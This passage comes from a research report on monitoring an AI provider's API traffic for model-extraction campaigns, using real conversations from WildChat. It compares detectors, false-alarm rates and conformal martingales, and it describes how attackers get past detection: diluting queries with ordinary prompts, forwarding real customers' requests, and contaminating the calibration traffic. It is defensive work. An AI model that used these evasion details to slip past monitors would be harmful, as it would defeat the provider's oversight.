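| 5 points | 0% → 5%; 5% → 0%; 5% → 10%; 10% → 5% | 59.7%; 62.7%; 57.4%; 62.6% |
| 9 points | 1% → 10% | 88.6% |
| 10 points | 0% → 10%; 10% → 0% | 90.0%; 93.9% |

With 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows containing 5% attack queries. Recomputing the threshold did not help because both batches in each calibration pair came from the contaminated pool, so the contamination largely cancelled out.

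### Calibrating on real weeks

Khilar tested the MMD and other monitors on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised IP address as an account. The first data set covered 56 weeks, with the last 24 used for testing. To set thresholds, Khilar scored benign windows from whole past weeks instead of shuffling queries or accounts. Shuffling would have removed similarities among ordinary users in the same week, such as students asking about the same homework.

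Even so, with a threshold based on the eight preceding weeks and a nominal level of 1%, the MMD flagged 11.6% of benign windows. The incoming and calibration scores used the same formula here, so no mismatch between them lowered the rate. Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later benign cases, because people's topics had changed and later weeks contained more extreme users.

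As in the API audits, larger samples make a test more sensitive to harmless differences such as this drift. Suppose one feature's average varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05, while its value varies between individual queries with a standard deviation of 1. A test at the 1% level that accounts only for sampling noise would flag 2% of benign windows with 100 queries, 24% of those with 1,500 and 61% of those with 10,000.

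A separate test of another monitor showed a similar pattern. Thresholds set on early weeks for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.8% for windows of 100 accounts and 56.2% for windows of 500. Recalibrating on recent weeks lowered these rates to 5.0% and 24.7%.

Khilar's most robust detector, hollowed selection, looks for accounts whose topics differ from recent traffic in the same way. It represents each account's difference from the previous four weeks of traffic as a vector, scales all vectors to the same length, and selects the group of accounts whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction. The score then measures how strongly that group concentrates on a broad topic without sending near-identical queries. An attacker who adds ordinary prompts to each account shortens its original vector but barely changes the vector's direction.

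### Zero alarms in 960 windows

Hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 benign windows at a nominal 1%. If the windows were independent and the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no alarms would be (1 − p)⁹⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/960) = 0.31%.

But the windows came from only 24 weeks, 40 per week, and those from the same week share accounts, news and trends. Treating each week as one observation gives

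1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%.

This larger bound holds however similar the windows within a week are, because a window's false-alarm rate cannot exceed the probability that its week contains at least one alarm. None of the 24 weeks contained an alarm. The calculation still treats the weeks as independent, although neighbouring weeks can share users and topics. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would require 299 weeks without an alarm, or almost six years.

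The same problem affects the threshold. Eight past weeks provide 320 calibration windows, but the few highest scores that determine the threshold at a 1% level can all come from one unusual week. If weeks are the exchangeable units, the rank rule cannot support a level below 1/9, or 11%, with eight past weeks, or below 3.1% with 31. A conformal threshold at 1% therefore has no finite-sample guarantee here, even when it performs well in tests.

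### A test on 17 later weeks

Khilar designed hollowed selection after seeing results from the 24 test weeks, so those results are optimistic. Khilar then fixed every design choice and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using the preceding 31 weeks as the initial calibration history. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that sent about as many queries as ordinary users did.

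At a nominal 1%, the main detectors had these results:

| Detector | False alarms | Campaign using a maths data set | Same campaign, half ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |

Multi-outlier selection checks up to 20 groups instead of one. The two-scale test selects its group without first scaling the accounts to equal length.

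False-alarm rates of about twice the nominal level are much lower than the MMD's 11.6%, but the evidence comes from one summer. Each detector raised false alarms in only two or three of the 17 weeks. For a detector with false alarms in two weeks, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of weeks with a false alarm is 1.5% to 36%. With a second sentence encoder, the three detectors had false-alarm rates between 0% and 1.3%, but the data came from the same weeks.

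The setting was also easier than a large provider's. The 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window, but 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that combined good detection with a usable false-alarm rate. WildChat contains consumer chats, and an IP address can represent several people.

Some legitimate customers also behave like attackers. When Khilar simulated a benign team running a maths benchmark from ten accounts, hollowed selection flagged it every time. The reported false-alarm rate doesn't include such cases, because the benign windows contained only recorded WildChat traffic. The rate could be much higher for a provider with many customers who evaluate models.

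Khilar proves that such similarity limits any query-based detector. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of other traffic, a benign group sends queries with the same distribution as the campaign's. A detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α then catches the campaign with probability at most α/π, because it flags the benign group equally often. With α = 1% and π = 10%, the detection probability is at most 10%. A campaign that forwards real customers' requests may come close to this case, although Khilar did not simulate one.

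### Testing every week

False alarms accumulate over weekly tests, as they do over monthly API audits. If weeks are independent and the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is 15%. At the measured rate of 1.9%, the chance is 26% over 16 weeks and 63% over a year. In Khilar's simulations on the later weeks, a quarter of the benign runs triggered an alarm within 16 weeks. This estimate is rough because 17 weeks of data cannot provide many independent 16-week runs.

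A conformal test martingale limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. Each week, the provider computes a conformal p-value by ranking the new score among past scores, then converts it into the factor

e(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

This formula is the average of κp^(κ−1) over all κ between 0 and 1. Each of those functions has a mean of 1 when p is uniform, so e(p) does too. The provider starts at 1, multiplies by each week's factor, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α.

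| p-value for the week | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1/321 (highest among 320 past scores) | 9.4 |
| 1% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

If benign scores are exchangeable and have no ties, and each new score joins the history, successive ranks are independent. Each week's expected factor is then at most 1, whatever the earlier ranks were. As with the e-process for watermarks, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the product ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

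The drawback is a slower alarm, because even an obvious campaign can multiply the product by only a limited factor each week. With 320 past scores, two weeks at the maximum give 9.4 × 9.4, or about 89, so reaching 100 takes three weeks. Quiet weeks add to the delay by reducing the product. After ten weeks with p = 50%, the product is about 0.011, and an alarm then takes five weeks at the maximum factor.

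In Khilar's experiments with the two-scale test, an ordinary weekly threshold typically caught the maths campaign in the first week, while the martingale took three weeks. That delay would have let a small model trained on the answers gain 12.7 percentage points on a maths benchmark instead of 8.8. When half the prompts were ordinary, the martingale's typical delay in the original test weeks rose from three weeks to 15. In the later test weeks, neither method usually raised an alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar did not test the martingale with hollowed selection, which detected such mixed campaigns better.

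The martingale's guarantee still depends on exchangeability. Attackers can break exchangeability by influencing the traffic used for calibration, and drift breaks it without any attacker. A new but harmless trend that produces the highest score three weeks in a row could trigger a false alarm. Using one score per week would avoid treating 40 related windows as separate evidence, but would delay alarms. With 31 past weeks, the martingale can grow by a factor of at most 2.3 per week, so an alarm takes at least six weeks. With a rolling history of eight weeks, the largest factor is 1.2 and an alarm takes at least 26 weeks.
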